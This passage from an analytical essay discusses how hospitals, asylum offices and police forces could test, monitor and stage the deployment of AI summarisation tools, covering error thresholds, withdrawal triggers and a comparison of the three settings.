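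These test records should stay private. When Wu and colleagues gave two models the answers to the public part of their test, both scored almost perfectly on that part but not on the secret part. A supplier that knew a hospital's test records could tune its tool to them, even unintentionally.

Testers should also use the product as staff will use it. Medical AI products did worse when Wu and colleagues typed cases in by hand than when software sent the cases directly, although the two kinds of test took place at different times. A supplier's results from the underlying model may not hold for the version doctors use.

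A switch to a different product, like Stanford's, calls for a completely new test.

### What should trigger withdrawal

One severe error should trigger an immediate investigation, but not always permanent withdrawal. A tool that makes one severe error in 5,000 summaries would make about four a year at a hospital that produces 20,000, but the hospital's doctors might make more. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that at Stanford, the only rating of likely moderate harm led to an immediate review by two independent investigators. A hospital could suspend the tool for similar patients until such a review is complete.

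For less serious errors, a hospital should set a threshold for investigating. Suppose 2% of a tool's summaries normally have a material error, and the hospital checks a random 200 each month. It should expect to find about four faulty summaries. If it investigates whenever it finds nine or more, chance alone will cause a false alarm about one month in 50. If the error rate rises to 6%, the hospital has about an 85% chance of reaching that threshold in the first month.

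AI checkers can help with monitoring even though their individual warnings are often wrong. A hospital could run the detector from Lin and colleagues on every summary and see whether the number of suspected omissions jumps after an update.

Some faults justify withdrawing a tool whatever its overall error rate. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial products recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations, rewriting what the patient said as something the doctor had found. Because this fault can recur in any telephone consultation, a clinic should stop using the tool for telephone consultations until the supplier has fixed the fault.

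### Three cases

The same tests would look different in a hospital, an asylum office and a police force:

| | Discharge summary for the treating doctor | Asylum interview summary for a caseworker | Police summary for a charging decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The doctor's own summary | The caseworker's usual reading of the transcript | The officer's own summary |
| Example of a severe error | A drug allergy is missing | A threat to the applicant's life is missing | An invented detail identifies the suspect |
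| Groups to test separately | Patients with long stays or several illnesses | Applicants by language and nationality | Witnesses who use dialect or an interpreter |
| Who could spot the error | The doctor who treated the patient | The applicant, if she receives a copy | The investigating officer, and later the defence |

Mrs A's hospital could justify using an AI draft of her discharge summary if the doctor who treated her edits it. In most blind comparisons, AI summaries were similar in overall quality to doctors' summaries. TechTarget reports that omissions from the AI drafts at Stanford mostly concerned plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about a diagnosis, or details that deserved more emphasis. The researchers thought physicians could identify these when reviewing the draft, which is plausible for a doctor who knows the patient.

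The evidence does not yet show that severe errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000, or that the drafts are safe after very long stays. The hospital should therefore check a random sample of drafts against the full records every month, starting with several hundred drafts. It should not send unedited drafts to family doctors, because nobody has shown that a reader who has never met Mrs A would notice the missing nodule.

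The Home Office's asylum summary tool would fail these tests. If the specialists' second check is right, they failed about 15% of the summaries they checked between April and July 2026. If those summaries were a random sample, the true rate would be at least 10%, even allowing for chance. Some of the faults may have been too minor to change a decision, but the Home Office has published no breakdown. It also has not shown that the tool passes the tests for separate groups and traceability.

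A test on closed appeals could still show that the tool is better than a tired caseworker. Until then, it would be defensible to give the summary to a caseworker who has already read the transcript, and to give the applicant a copy. This would save little time, but the summary might include something the caseworker missed.

A police force could not yet justify using AI summaries for charging decisions, because nobody has published error rates for them. It could start by testing them on closed cases, where an officer's summary already exists, and have a prosecutor and a defence lawyer compare both versions with the file. Every detail that identifies a suspect should link to the recording or statement it came from.

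Monitoring would be harder for a police force than for a hospital. Because most defendants plead guilty, a force that waited for courts to find errors would miss most of them. Its random checks should therefore include cases that ended in a guilty plea. Like a doctor who knows the patient, the investigating officer can catch many errors, but may be slow to notice that a summary leaves out something helpful to the defence.

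### Would these standards block useful tools?

Standards like these could keep people from using a tool that is already better than current practice. In the earlier invented example, a five-minute skim catches 70 of every 100 lung nodules and an AI summary includes 90. If a hospital handles 1,000 such charts while it gathers evidence, its doctors could miss 200 nodules that the summaries would have shown them. Hospitals also do not require new doctors to write 3,000 clean summaries before writing one for a real patient.

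Wu and colleagues similarly argue that AI advice should be compared with the alternatives. In their test, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst AI model. A rule that banned every model with a known rate of severe errors would have left those patients with the most dangerous option, which was doing nothing.

Supporters of this objection assume that the tool is better, which is what the tests are supposed to determine. But they are right that a hospital cannot wait for complete evidence before using the tool at all, because some of the evidence can come only from use.

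Staged use is one way to solve this problem. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* (Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of AI documents that explain discharge reports to patients in simpler language at a hospital in Brescia, Italy. The researchers planned to refine the system on 20 cases before enrolling 200 patients. The treating physician reads every document first and withholds any that are unsuitable. The ordinary discharge report remains the official one. The study began collecting data in May 2026.

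A summary tool could go through similar stages:

1. The organisation runs it on closed cases, where nobody acts on the result.
2. People who know the case receive the summaries, and someone checks every one against the source record.
3. If the error rate is low enough, the organisation checks a random sample instead.
4. People may rely on a summary in place of part of the record, but only for uses in which severe errors have proved rarer than an agreed limit.

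The organisation needs to set a pass mark for each stage beforehand. The Home Office checked every summary at first but later checked only a sample, even though its specialists had rejected 9% of summaries in the pilot.

In the early stages of staged use, checking every summary takes up most or all of the time the tool saves, so the organisation gains evidence about the tool before it gains efficiency. Suppliers could pay for part of the checking, since they gain from a successful test. Staged use also carries some risk for the people whose records are in the early live stages. In a hospital, a doctor who knows the patient can reduce that risk. An asylum office has no such safeguard when the caseworker has never met the applicant, but it can test the tool on thousands of closed claims without putting anyone at risk of removal.
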